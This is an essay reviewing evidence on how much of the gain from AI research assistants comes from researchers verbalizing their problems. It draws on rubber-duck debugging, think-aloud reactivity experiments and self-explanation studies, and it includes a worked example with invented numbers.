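# How much of AI research assistance is the human thinking aloud

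## The question, and why putting a thought into words might change it

AI research assistants use large language models such as GPT and Claude to answer questions, search the literature, write code and work through proofs. Many researchers who use them report large gains in speed. But researchers must first describe the problem in words, and people have believed for centuries that describing a problem can help solve it even when nobody answers. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from the researcher's own reasoning. No study appears to have measured that part directly. The indirect evidence comes from psychology studies that asked people to talk while they worked, trials that gave only some people AI help, and users' accounts and chat records.

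Dan Q (2026), in *Once You're Asking the Right Question, You Don't Need To Ask!*, describes a case where the human did all the thinking. Dan Q, a software developer, had joined an unfamiliar project after a colleague left, and the program kept failing with an error message that gave no cause. No teammate was awake to ask, so Dan Q began typing to Claude. The first draft only asked why pressing "Save" gave an error. A better question would include the data the browser had sent and the server's full reply, so Dan Q looked those up and pasted them in. The top line of the reply showed a failed call to another service, so Dan Q added that service's log, which mentioned a third service. Dan Q began a sentence about what the third service reported and, while going to fetch the report, noticed that the service was running an old branch of the code. Switching it to the main branch fixed the problem.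 The whole process took a few minutes, and Dan Q never sent the prompt.

The prompts in the post are figurative, and Dan Q admits to taking liberties with the details. The useful part is the end, where Dan Q supposes that typing into a plain text editor would have worked as well, but isn't sure the motivation to do it would have been there.

### An old idea

The German writer Heinrich von Kleist gave the classic account in an essay that Pastelegram publishes in English as *On the Gradual Construction of Thoughts While Speaking* and dates to 1808. Kleist advises a friend that when silent thought doesn't solve a problem, he should discuss it with the next acquaintance he meets, who need not be clever or give advice. When Kleist was stuck on a legal dispute or an algebra problem, he would mention it to his sister, who knew neither law nor algebra, and promptly find the solution. He adapts the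 French proverb that appetite comes with eating to say that the idea comes with speaking (*l'idée vient en parlant*).

Kleist also has a theory of why talking helps. He begins a sentence with only an obscure inkling of his thought, and his mind then has to find an ending that fits. He draws out his conjunctions to give himself time. His sister helps too, because he is spurred on when she gestures as if to interrupt, and a listener's look of comprehension at half a thought can give the speaker the other half. He adds that speaking does nothing for thinking that is already finished before the speaking starts, a condition that later versions of the idea tend to drop.

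Programmers found the same thing. Kernighan and Pike (1999), in *The Practice of Programming*, recommend explaining faulty code to someone else, because a few sentences often lead to an embarrassed "Never mind". They mention a university computer center that kept a teddy bear near its help desk and required students to explain their bugs to it before they could speak to a human. Programmers now call the practice rubber ducking, a name that comes from *The Pragmatic Programmer*, by Andrew Hunt and David Thomas. In the passage quoted in Atomic Object's *You’ve Gotta Pick Up the Ducky*, the listener is a person who looks over the programmer's shoulder and nods constantly, like a rubber duck in a bathtub, without needing to say a word. There was also a real duck, which a research assistant named Greg Pugh carried around to talk to.

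A question written for an internet forum is a step closer to an AI prompt. Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, explains in Coding Horror's *Rubber Duck Problem Solving* that the site makes people describe their problem in detail, explain why they need the answer, and report what they have tried. Many users told him that they solved the problem while writing this out. Tim Post says on the podcast SE Radio that people who set out to write the perfect question often collected enough evidence to solve the problem themselves and never posted the question.

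Some working developers still recommend the method. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (Starr and Storey, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 developers about finding the causes of unexpected behavior in software. Seven recommended rubber ducking or, in one case, talking to a professor's bear on a filing cabinet. One interviewee wrote draft emails to hypothetical developers.

These stories are weak evidence because they are all remembered successes. Someone who explained a bug to a rubber duck and learned nothing is unlikely to talk about it, and the people who did find the bug can't know whether they would have found it anyway after ten more minutes of silently looking at the code.

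Some people say AI does this for them. In *AI and the value of thinking out loud*, D'Arcy Norman describes giving a chatbot a draft of an idea, rejecting one reformulation after another, getting an idea from the rejections, and then writing the piece without the chatbot. Norman says the value came from thinking out loud. In *Why I explain my problems to a robot*, Emma Klint calls the practice "robot ducking". Klint typed out to Claude a tangle of decisions about buying socks, and says the relief came mostly from having to put them into sentences rather than from Claude's advice on brands.

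In *Why talking to LLMs has improved my thinking*, Philip O'Toole describes nearly the reverse, though he sounds as if he agrees with them. In his account, the model puts into words things he had long understood but could not write down clearly, which a rubber duck could not do, and he then examines and rearranges what it wrote. O'Toole also reports that he now tries to phrase his thoughts precisely when no model is at hand. If this works, it would make him better at working without AI and so shrink any difference later measured between his work with and without it.

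### Three levels of putting thoughts into words

"Thinking out loud" covers several activities that psychologists have good reason to distinguish. Verbalization, the broadest term, means putting one's thoughts into spoken or written words while working on a problem. Thinking aloud is narrower and means saying thoughts as they come, without being asked to explain or justify them. Self-explanation means coming up with reasons, causes or connections for oneself, to make sense of material or of one's own steps.

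The distinction goes back to "Verbal Reports as Data", a 1980 paper by the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. They wanted to know when scientists can trust what people say about their thinking. For those reports to be trustworthy, talking must not change the thinking. When being asked to think aloud changes how well someone performs, psychologists call the change reactivity. The user-research firm MeasuringU summarizes Ericsson and Simon's three levels.

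At Level 1, the words are already in the person's mind and the person only has to say them, as when someone reads a text aloud. At Level 2, the thought is in another form, such as an image or a movement, and the person puts it into words, as when people describe their actions during a task. Doing so takes little or no extra processing. At Level 3, the person has to report something that was not in attention, such as a motive or an explanation, which takes substantial new thinking. Ericsson and Simon excluded Level 3 from thinking aloud because it can alter the process the scientist wants to observe.

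Güss (2018), in *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, shows how small the difference in wording can be. A reminder to "keep talking" probably leaves the train of thought undisturbed, but "Tell me why you did this" changes it, because the person must now construct an answer. This contaminates a psychologist's data, though it may help someone who is stuck on a problem. The benefit to expect therefore depends a good deal on the level at which a person verbalizes.

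Prompts fall at different levels. A pasted error message with "fix this" under it is close to Level 1, and the writer has hardly verbalized anything. A stream of half-formed remarks like those Norman describes is mostly Level 2. A full brief that sets out the goal, what the researcher has tried, why it failed and what they suspect is mostly Level 3, because people usually have to work out reasons and suspicions before they can write them down. Dan Q's draft began near Level 1 and moved up from there.

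This placement is an inference from the definitions, and it fits slightly awkwardly because Ericsson and Simon had in mind people who talk during a task. A prompt is written, often during a pause in the work, and the writer can revise it. Still, the placement suggests that experiments on thinking aloud are a poor guide to how writing a careful brief affects the writer's thinking, and that experiments on self-explanation are a better one.

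### What the words could be doing

The most familiar proposal is that putting a thought into words exposes its gaps, because a missing step is harder to overlook when you have to state every step than when you think in silence. A University of Sydney explainer (2025) gives the example of someone who defends a half-built piece of furniture to an uninterested partner, recites the instructions, and stops at the step that never got done. One Stack Overflow user quoted by Atwood regularly discovers that their question makes no sense, spends fifteen minutes rethinking it, and realizes that the whole approach was wrong.

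The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a research example in his section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025). He wanted to know whether a certain set of functions was compact, which means roughly that any sequence from the set has a part that settles down to a limit. The functions in question had to stay below a bell-shaped curve, and so did their Fourier transforms. GPT-5 answered no, and offered a standard family, the Hermite functions, as a counterexample. Gowers accepted this. Later, while writing a paragraph about the episode, he began to doubt it. Each Hermite function does eventually drop below the curve, but the counterexample needed a single curve lying above all of them at once. He asked GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version, which proved that no such curve exists, and the set he cared about now looks compact after all. So writing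 exposed an error in an AI's answer that reading the answer had not. (He was writing for human readers at the time, and the AI then did the checking, so neither side gets all the credit.)

If the benefit comes from noticing gaps, it should arrive before the model replies, and the model's quality should not affect it. Dan Q's case and Post's complicate this, because the unfinished description led people to gather evidence, and that evidence contained the answer. This could count as a benefit of putting the problem into words, since the gap in the text prompted the search. But a checklist item such as "look at the logs of every service" might have prompted the same search without a written description.

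Kleist's theory is instead about drawing new inferences. The person already knows the necessary facts but has never put them together, and composing the sentence does that. Atwood retells a story in which a worker has to ask a stuffed duck what keeps a sprinkler pipe from jumping out of its hanger when the sprinkler goes off. Halfway through the question, the worker, who already knew about the threaded rod that holds up the hanger, realizes that it can be run all the way down to the top of the pipe. Psychologists study this as the self-explanation effect, and *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) links both this effect and rubber ducking to setting out one's thoughts for an AI tool.

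A brief should therefore help when the researcher already knows enough to work out the answer, and do little when a fact is missing. When Gowers asked GPT-5 his first question in the same episode, it replied with a proof that relied on the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had never heard of. Describing his problem more fully would hardly have given him the lemma. Kleist's condition also applies, so a prompt that reports a conclusion its author has already reached should yield nothing new.

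Writing may also relieve working memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to at the moment. Starr and Storey describe troubleshooting as a sustained load on attention and working memory, and one of their developers talked about keeping a plan small enough to fit in the head. A written list doesn't have that limit. Dan Q typed out what the next piece of evidence would be before fetching it, in case of interruption, and Kernighan and Pike advise keeping records during a long search because people lose track of what they have tried. If this explanation is right, typing a prompt should help more than dictating one, a notebook should help as much as a chatbot, and the benefit should grow with the number of things to keep in mind.

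The last proposal is that having an audience in mind helps. One developer in Starr and Storey's study thought the questions themselves did little. The developer credited preparing to explain the problem to someone who knew nothing about it, and organizing one's thoughts until they would make sense to an outsider. This gives the AI the role of an imagined reader, which the other mechanisms do not. Experiments with robots and other listeners that add little can test whether an imagined reader is enough.

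This idea also implies that the benefit should be larger when the writer thinks the reader knows less. A chatbot with no information about a project needs a full explanation. In Dan Q's case, Claude had access to almost all the same code, logs and tools as the developer, and Dan Q wrote more only in the hope of a faster and cheaper answer. As assistants gather more of the context themselves, people have less reason to explain, so this part of the benefit should shrink.

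### What else is in the gain

Suppose a researcher finishes a task sooner with an assistant than the same person would have done with no AI and no request to verbalize. Call that second condition the silent baseline. The difference is one form of uplift, the usual name for how much more, or how much faster, people produce with AI than without it. As a first approximation it breaks up like this:

*gain = verbalization benefit + instruction benefit + expectation + content of the replies + work done by the AI − time spent prompting and checking*

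The verbalization benefit comes from the human reasoning better because they put their thoughts into words, while the instruction benefit comes from the AI doing better work because it has a fuller description. The programmers in *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (2025) reported getting more useful answers when they wrote precise prompts with explicit requirements and when they broke a problem into parts. But breaking a problem into parts is also a good way to understand it, so a user who does this and gets a better result can't tell from the result how much of the improvement came from their own reasoning and how much from the AI's work.

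Expectation covers the effects of just believing that help is available, such as trying harder, persisting longer, or starting at all. Dan Q writes of needing only "the illusion of something that might be able to help". An experimenter can test for these effects with a sham AI, a system that participants are told will help them but that gives no help.

A reply can help even when its content is bad. Gowers calls this the "That clearly doesn't work ... but wait a minute!" phenomenon, and he notes that human collaborators have the same effect on him. Norman's rejected reformulations are at least as much an example of this as of verbalization, whatever Norman's own verdict, because a rubber duck would not have offered them.

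The AI also does some of the work itself. GPT-5 took 22 seconds to produce the proof with the unfamiliar lemma, and Gowers estimates that it saved him between one and three hours. In another problem, he proposed ways of building a graph that would pass for random, and GPT-5 Pro found the flaw in each within seconds. That was in November 2025, and a stronger model does more of this work, while the benefit of putting a thought into words stays about the same.

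Working with a model also has drawbacks. Gowers had to chase a reference that didn't exist before the model gave him a real one. Writing a description takes effort too, and *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* warns that the effort may exceed what the user gains. Participants in its study of investment decisions suggested entering their trades directly and saving natural language for the reasons behind them. The suggestion makes sense in terms of Ericsson and Simon's levels, because it removes the typing that takes no thought and keeps the explaining.

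### The same task four ways

The formula treats the terms as separate amounts that add up, but they may not, as an example with invented numbers shows. A researcher can do a task with or without an AI, and with or without first writing a full brief. Each figure is the total time, including any writing, prompting and checking.

| | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No full brief (silence, or a bare prompt to the AI) | 10 hours | 6 hours |
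| Full brief | 8.5 hours | 5 hours |

Going from silence to an AI with a full brief saves 5 hours. How much of that is due to the brief?

If we start from silence and add the brief first, the time falls from 10 hours to 8.5, so the brief accounts for 30% of the 5 hours saved. Adding the AI then cuts the time from 8.5 hours to 5, which is the other 70%. If we instead add the AI first, with a bare prompt, the time falls from 10 hours to 6, and adding the brief then cuts it to 5. In that order, the brief accounts for 20% of the savings and the AI for 80%.

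Both calculations are correct. They differ because the AI catches some of the errors that the researcher would have caught while writing the brief. Half an hour of the saving can therefore be credited to either the brief or the AI, depending on which is counted first. Averaging the two results gives a single figure of 25%, but this is only a convention for dividing that half hour.

The comparison also depends on whether savings are measured in hours or as a proportion. With the AI present, the brief saves fewer hours (1 against 1.5) but a slightly larger share of the time the work would otherwise have taken (about 17% against 15%). A researcher who reports "twice as fast" and one who reports "five hours saved" can therefore describe the same afternoon and disagree about whether writing a brief matters more or less when there is an AI to read it.

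When the brief comes last, the hour it saves, which is the 20%, combines a verbalization benefit (the researcher thinks better for having written it) and an instruction benefit (the AI works better for having received it). These can't be separated using the four times in the table. They could be separated by adding a fifth condition, in which the researcher writes the full brief but the AI receives only the bare prompt, fixed in advance so that nothing from the brief leaks into it. If the task then takes 5.7 hours, writing the brief has saved 0.3 hours through the researcher's own thinking, and giving it to the AI saves the remaining 0.7. The verbalization benefit would be 6% of the whole gain, well below either of the figures for the brief. If the fifth time were different, the verbalization benefit could be most of the 20%, or nothing.

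These figures assume that the researcher would otherwise have worked in silence. Plenty of researchers write careful notes anyway. For them the comparison should start from 8.5 hours, so the AI saves 3.5, and that gain doesn't include the benefit of verbalizing because they already had it. For someone like Dan Q, who might not have written anything without an AI to write to, silence is the right baseline, and the AI deserves some credit for prompting the writing even if it never reads it. The human share also changes as models improve. If a stronger model cuts the time with a full brief from 5 hours to 2, the 1.5 hours that the brief saves on its own fall from 30% of the gain to about 19%, even though the writing helped the researcher just as much. A percentage for the human share therefore means little without knowing what the person would have done without the AI and in what order the savings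 were counted.

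## Experiments on thinking aloud while solving problems

Psychologists have long run a comparison that studies of AI help lack. They give two groups the same problems without assistance, ask one group to talk while working and the other to stay silent, and count the solutions. Most were testing for reactivity, which is whether thinking aloud changes performance, but the silent group can also serve as the silent baseline. The difference between the groups then estimates the verbalization benefit, which can be negative.

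### The average effect of talking

The broadest summary is a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, which pooled the results of 94 studies. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that the effect of thinking aloud on performance depended on the instructions. People who only had to say what was already going through their minds performed about as well as people who kept silent. People who had to add something, such as an explanation of their thoughts, performed better. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

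The line between running commentary and explanation is roughly where Ericsson and Simon's three levels would put it. If this carries over to prompts, typing a running commentary to a chatbot does not in itself help a researcher, but having to explain the problem does.

An average effect near zero could still come from a method that helps on half of all tasks and hurts on the other half, though. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* describes ten experiments with website tasks in which talking mostly made little difference to completion rates. But in one experiment the talkers' rate was 24 percentage points lower than the silent group's, and in another it was 23 points higher. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, point out that failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. To show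 that, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is small enough to ignore, and earlier studies of this question had relied on ordinary significance tests.

### Tasks on which plain talking changed the result

In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students do four kinds of task, each under a different reporting condition. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads. It made no reliable difference on anagrams or on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people pick the missing piece of a patterned grid. Each result comes from only six students, although each student did 45 scored trials.

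The gain on gambles is harder to explain than the loss on addition, where talking competes with remembering what to carry. A typical pair offered a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30, and the student had to pick the one worth more on average. That takes two multiplications (about $2.21 against $2.32), and it is tempting to guess instead. Russo and colleagues suggest that students stopped taking shortcuts because an experimenter could hear their working, though they call this speculation. Students who solved problems silently but knew they would have to report their thoughts afterwards mostly showed changes in the same direction, so some of the effect seems to come from expecting to give an account. If so, accountability improved the choices more than talking did, and someone typing to a chatbot may feel less accountable.

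Thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test on which it had not helped Russo's students. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, gave a short form of the test to 30 younger and 31 older people, then repeated the experiment with 30 more older people, whose average age was 73. Older people who thought aloud scored higher than those who worked silently, with effect sizes (d) of 0.73 and 0.92. IQ scales usually set one standard deviation at 15 points, so an effect of 0.73 equals the eleven points in the title. The younger adults did not improve, and talking made no difference to the other tasks, including mental multiplication. This fits the idea that Russo's students did sums they would otherwise have skipped, rather than getting better at multiplying. Fox and Charness found no sign that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant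 information, and the gain has no accepted explanation.

A task closer to research gave the opposite result. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, asked 60 psychology students to interpret line graphs with three variables, such as how maize yield depends on plant density and nitrogen. One group thought aloud while studying each graph. Another studied it silently for as long as they liked, then told the experimenter what they had understood. The silent group interpreted more graphs correctly. Two other groups thought aloud, one alone in the room and the other with a spoken summary at the end, and both did about as badly as the first group. So neither the experimenter's presence nor the chance to sum up explains the difference.

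The silent students also put their interpretation into words, but only after they had formed it. An earlier experiment by the same pair found that written interpretations of such graphs were more accurate and detailed than spoken ones, but did not show whether writing helped or speaking hurt. The later result suggests that speaking hurt. People usually type their prompts and can stop to think before each sentence, so writing a prompt may interfere with their thinking less than having to talk without a break.

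### Whether talking blocks insight

The best-known evidence that talking can do harm concerns insight problems, which people solve by seeing them in a new way rather than by a series of steps. In one, a dealer sees a bronze coin marked "544 B.C." and knows it is fake. Reasoning about bronze doesn't help. The solver has to remember what "B.C." stands for and realize that nobody at the time could have stamped it on a coin.

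The first experiment in *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) is closer to writing a prompt than most experiments in this literature. Students had six minutes for each of six insight problems. After two minutes the experimenters stopped them for 90 seconds. One group wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, including their strategies and any solutions they had tried, while the other did a crossword. The writers solved 36% of the problems and the crossword group 46%. In a second experiment the figures were 37% and 48%, and a group that nobody interrupted solved 51%, so the gap was due to the writers doing worse rather than the crossword break helping.

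However, the writers in the first experiment were already about six points behind at the two-minute mark, before anyone had written a word, though a gap of that size could be chance. They knew the interruption was coming, and Schooler and colleagues suspect they had begun composing their reports in their heads. On one problem in the second experiment, a few students wrote the correct answer in their notes without recognizing it. Writing to a notebook wouldn't have helped them, but an AI that read the notes could have told them they were done, which would be a benefit of the reply rather than of the writing.

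Two more experiments used ordinary thinking aloud and added stepwise problems of similar difficulty. In the last one, the talkers' success rate on insight problems was 35 percentage points lower than the silent group's, but the groups differed by less than two points on the stepwise problems. If talking only used up attention, it should have hurt both. Schooler and colleagues argue instead that the missing idea grows stronger in memory outside awareness, and that talking keeps attention on whatever is easy to say, which is usually the approach that isn't working. In *The ineffability of insight*, Schooler and Melcher (1995) again found that talking hurt performance only on insight problems.

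One condition makes the theory harder to apply outside the laboratory. Some students got a hint that a few of the problems would need a fresh approach, and that they should look for one if they got stuck. Among students given the hint, those who talked did worse than those who stayed silent on both kinds of problem, by 22 points on the insight problems and 29 on the stepwise ones. The proposed explanation is that students began searching ordinary problems for a hidden trick, and that talking interferes with this kind of search on any problem. If so, the harm depends on how someone is thinking as well as on the problem. Researchers aren't told which kind of problem they have, and they presumably search for hidden tricks often.

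Other psychologists then failed to find the effect. Fleck and Weisberg (2004) used a classic puzzle about fixing a candle to a wall, gave people more practice in thinking aloud, and saw no difference between 34 talkers and 18 silent solvers. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and problem solving*, ran a much larger test, with 80 students and 32 problems. They suspected that Schooler's team had mixed up whether a problem needs insight with whether it is spatial. At least two of the three insight problems in the key experiments were spatial (one asks the solver to turn a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them), while the stepwise problems were mostly verbal. Talking about a picture means translating it into words, which could make a problem harder to solve whether or not it needs insight.

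The study used eight problems of each of four types: spatial insight, verbal insight, spatial stepwise and verbal stepwise. Students who thought aloud had a lower solution rate than silent students on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. There was no such split between insight and stepwise problems, with students who thought aloud doing worse on 9 of the 16 insight problems and 8 of the 16 stepwise ones. The differences were also small. On the coin triangle, which Schooler's team had used too, 65% of silent students and 58% of those thinking aloud succeeded. Part of the 35-point gap that Schooler's team had found probably came from the choice of problems, because for its later experiments the team had picked the three insight problems that showed the strongest effect in its earlier ones.

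Ball, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *When Distraction Helps*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They gave 96 people three spatial insight problems, with seven and a half minutes for each. Halfway through, the people thinking aloud were well behind those working silently, but by the end they had solved 56% of the problems and the silent group 53%. A short time limit would therefore make thinking aloud look harmful, while a longer one, such as the ten minutes Fleck and Weisberg allowed, would not. People who repeatedly counted from one to seven while they worked did better than the silent group, as did people who heard a recording of someone else counting. Both kinds of counting interfere with inner speech, which suggests that people in the silent group talk to themselves quite a lot in their heads.

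### The largest effects in both directions

Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, report much bigger effects than any of these. They tested 120 students individually at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Half got an insight problem, in which five lines form a deer looking to the right and the solver must move one line to make it look another way. The other half got a stepwise problem, in which the solver must work out which number each letter in a sum stands for. In each half, 30 students thought aloud and 30 stayed silent. The experimenters reminded those thinking aloud to speak if they fell silent for more than 15 seconds. For both groups, they counted solutions reached within ten minutes.

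Verbalizing cut the share of students who solved the deer problem from 57% to 13% (about 17 of 30 to 4) and raised the share who solved the letter sum from 30% to 80% (9 to 24). Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The meaning of the differences is less certain, because the experiment used only one problem of each kind. The deer is a drawing and the letter sum is made of symbols, so the experiment has the same mixture of spatial and insight factors that Gilhooly's team criticized. Any other peculiarity of the two puzzles could also matter. The instructions complicate the results too, because students had to explain the procedure they were using as well as think aloud in the standard way, which adds a Level 3 demand. That could account for the gain on the letter sum, since the 2011 meta-analysis found that explaining helps and plain reporting doesn't. The 50-point gain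 is therefore weak evidence about plain thinking aloud.

The table shows the main results. The row for Schooler's team compares students who wrote down their strategies with students who worked without interruption.

| Experiment | Problems | Time limit | Silent | Verbalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooler and colleagues, second experiment | Insight, mixed | 6 min | 51% | 37% |
| Gilhooly and colleagues | Insight, verbal | 4 min | 65% | 64% |
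| | Insight, spatial | 4 min | 49% | 42% |
| | Stepwise, verbal | 4 min | 54% | 61% |
| | Stepwise, spatial | 4 min | 41% | 35% |
| Ball and colleagues | Insight, spatial | 7.5 min | 53% | 56% |
| Macchi and colleagues | Insight, spatial (deer) | 10 min | 57% | 13% |
| | Stepwise (letter sum) | 10 min | 30% | 80% |

The time limit can't fully explain the conflict, because Gilhooly's team allowed the least time and found no special harm to insight, while Macchi's team allowed the most and found the greatest harm. The deer problem was even one of the three that Ball's team used.

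Macchi and colleagues argue instead that forced, continuous talking is hard work. They think people restructure an insight problem through an unconscious but analytic process that needs mental effort, and that constant reporting diverts this effort. On this view, spontaneous talking and mindless counting would be harmless. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people did worse on an insight problem when they also had a demanding task, such as a crossword or sudoku, than when they had easy sums. Their explanation could explain why studies with different instructions disagree, but not why Gilhooly's talkers, who also had to keep talking, did as well as silent students on verbal insight problems.

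The spatial account has the best support because it comes from the only experiment here with enough problems to separate the two factors. It correctly predicts the direction of the effect on the deer problem, but not its size. *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving* (Nkenguruke, 2026), a smaller test of the same question, compared silence, thinking aloud and explaining on spatial and verbal problems of both kinds, and found no significant change in solution rates. With 28 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. After more than thirty years, it is still unsettled whether talking harms insight itself, independently of spatial thinking.

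### From puzzles to research work

Debugging and checking a proof line by line are mostly stepwise, and a benefit from verbalizing is most plausible there, but its size is unknown. Talking without explaining made no difference on Schooler's stepwise problems and came with a 7-point advantage on Gilhooly's verbal ones. Talking and explaining raised success on one letter sum by 50 points, but that result is not a good guide to what a researcher typically gains from writing a careful brief.

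Writing the brief may make things worse when the difficulty is a wrong assumption. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model's test score fell after retraining, and writes three paragraphs to an assistant about learning rates. If the score fell because somebody changed the test set, writing those paragraphs would only fix the researcher's attention more firmly on the training run. The verbalization benefit is then negative, and the AI has to make up for that loss before any gain appears. A comparison with the silent baseline would therefore understate what the AI contributed.

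Programmers' stories suggest the opposite, since some discovered while writing a question that their whole approach was wrong. These are remembered successes, but there is also an important difference from the experiments. Someone writing a question for strangers has to justify the approach, while a student told to keep talking can go on describing it indefinitely. No experiment here tests whether having to justify an approach keeps people from getting stuck.

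Thinking aloud while working with diagrams, geometry or plots warrants separate caution, given the results on spatial problems and graphs. For a researcher who only narrates, the most likely effect is that the work takes longer. MeasuringU reports about 20% more time on website tasks, and in Russo's experiment the increase ranged from 7% on mental addition to 44% on anagrams.

The researcher may not notice the extra time. In *Thinking aloud influences perceived time* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2015), 32 people solved code-breaking tasks and estimated how long each one took. Those who worked silently overestimated the time by 94% on average, and those who thought aloud by 47%. At those rates, 100 minutes of work would feel like 194 minutes in silence and 147 minutes when talking, so talking would seem to save about a quarter of the time without saving any. If typing to an assistant has a similar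 effect, which nobody seems to have tested, then people overestimate the time AI saves them for a reason unrelated to the AI.

These findings come from puzzles that take a few minutes and have one known answer. The solvers were mostly students, who needed no specialist knowledge and could not return to the problem the next day. One small exception is a pilot study by Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues (2012), *Does the thinking aloud condition affect the search for pulmonary nodules?*, in which seven academics in medical radiation sciences looked for lung nodules on 30 chest X-rays, both silently and while talking. Talking didn't significantly change their accuracy, but it delayed their first look at a nodule. Seven people are too few to rule out a meaningful gain or loss in accuracy.

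The time scale matters most for the claim that verbalizing harms insight. The participants who talked in Ball's study caught up within seven and a half minutes, and a delay of a few minutes is negligible in a month-long project. A researcher also doesn't talk continuously. Writing a brief might take half an hour, with days of silent thought before and after. In Schooler's first experiments, by contrast, participants wrote for 90 seconds out of seven and a half minutes, the equivalent of describing the problem for one working day in every five.

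## Experiments on explaining material to oneself

Writing a full brief is closer to explaining than to plain thinking aloud. Educational psychologists have studied in detail whether students learn more from new material when they explain it to themselves.

### What good learners did, and what prompting changed

*Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989), the founding study, had only eight participants, most of them undergraduates. They worked through four chapters of a college physics textbook, then talked aloud while studying three worked examples, in which the book solves a problem line by line. Finally, they solved 19 problems themselves. The four who did best averaged 82%, and the other four averaged 46%.

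Worked examples often leave out the reasons for their steps. In one, a block hangs from three strings that meet in a knot, and the book tells the reader to treat the knot as "the body" without explaining that the forces on it add up to zero, which makes the problem solvable. Three of the four good students said they didn't understand this line, but none of the poor students said so. Over a whole example, the good students noticed about nine times that they didn't understand something, and the poor students about once. The good students also made about 16 remarks explaining the physics, while the poor students made about four.

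The good students seem to have learned from their own explanations. Chi and colleagues broke Newton's laws into 12 components, and before studying the examples, both groups could state 5.5 on average. While explaining the examples, the good students stated three they hadn't mentioned before, and the poor students almost none. But Chi and colleagues divided the students by their results, so greater ability or interest may have led the good students both to explain more and to score higher.

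When the poor students commented on their own understanding, they mostly said that they understood. Someone who writes to an assistant only when stuck won't start a prompt if they wrongly think they understand.

*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) tested whether explaining causes the learning. Eighth-grade students were given a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system. Fourteen explained each sentence after reading it, and ten others read the passage twice. The passage said that a wall called the septum divides the heart in two, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. One student explained that the septum keeps the blood from getting mixed up, which the passage had not said. The explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage points from a test before the reading to one after it, and the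 rereaders' rose by 22. Eight of the 14 explainers finished with a correct overall picture of the circulation, compared with two of the nine rereaders who didn't already have one.

The explainers also got some help that the rereaders did not. At 22 points in the passage, the experimenter asked them what a body part was for, and followed up vague answers with questions such as "Flowing through what?" Part of the ten-point difference may therefore come from the experimenter's questions.

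Another problem is that two of the rereaders were probably explaining the passage to themselves silently, which makes the difference look too small. Each drew about 20 diagrams, and in the other group only students who explained a lot did that. Salle (2020) points out in *Analyzing Self-Explanations in Mathematics* that people can explain something to themselves without putting it into words. The experiments therefore measure what a request to explain adds to what people already do in their heads, and they can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of putting the explanation into words.

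### How large the effect is

In 2018, Kiran Bisra and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of 69 effect sizes from 64 reports, with 5,917 participants (detailed in Bisra 2020, *Inducing self-explanation*). Learners prompted or told to self-explain scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations (g) higher than the comparison groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average explainer does better than about 71% of the comparison group. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the gain is about 8 points. This is a respectable effect in education, but many individuals would not fit the pattern. A randomly chosen explainer would outscore a randomly chosen non-explainer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

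The table shows the results that bear most on research work, with each effect converted in the same way.

| | Effect sizes pooled | g | Share of comparison group that the average explainer outscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 69 | 0.55 | 71% |
| Task: studying text | 14 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Task: solving problems | 20 | 0.48 | 68% |
| Task: studying worked examples | 8 | 0.36 | 64% |
| Prompt: define or elaborate a concept | 13 | 0.87 | 81% |
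| Prompt: explain a part of the material | 12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| Prompt: justify a choice | 20 | 0.42 | 66% |
| Prompt: explain one's own planning or performance | 3 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Comparison group got no extra explanation | 41 | 0.67 | 75% |
| Comparison group got a ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 | 64% |

The differences between tasks could be chance. There is better evidence that the kind of explanation matters. Prompts about concepts did reliably better than prompts about the learner's own planning or performance, whose effect was not distinguishable from zero. The usual message to an AI assistant, "here is what I tried and what I plan to do next", is a report on planning and performance, so writing it may not help the user much. Saying why an attempt failed is closer to justification, which had a moderate effect. However, only three studies used planning prompts, and a modest benefit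 from them is still possible.

The average could also be too high because studies that found no benefit went unpublished. Bisra calculates that it would take 274 missing studies with no effect to bring the average below 0.1, so the benefit is very unlikely to be zero. But about 69 such studies of typical size would cut the average in half.

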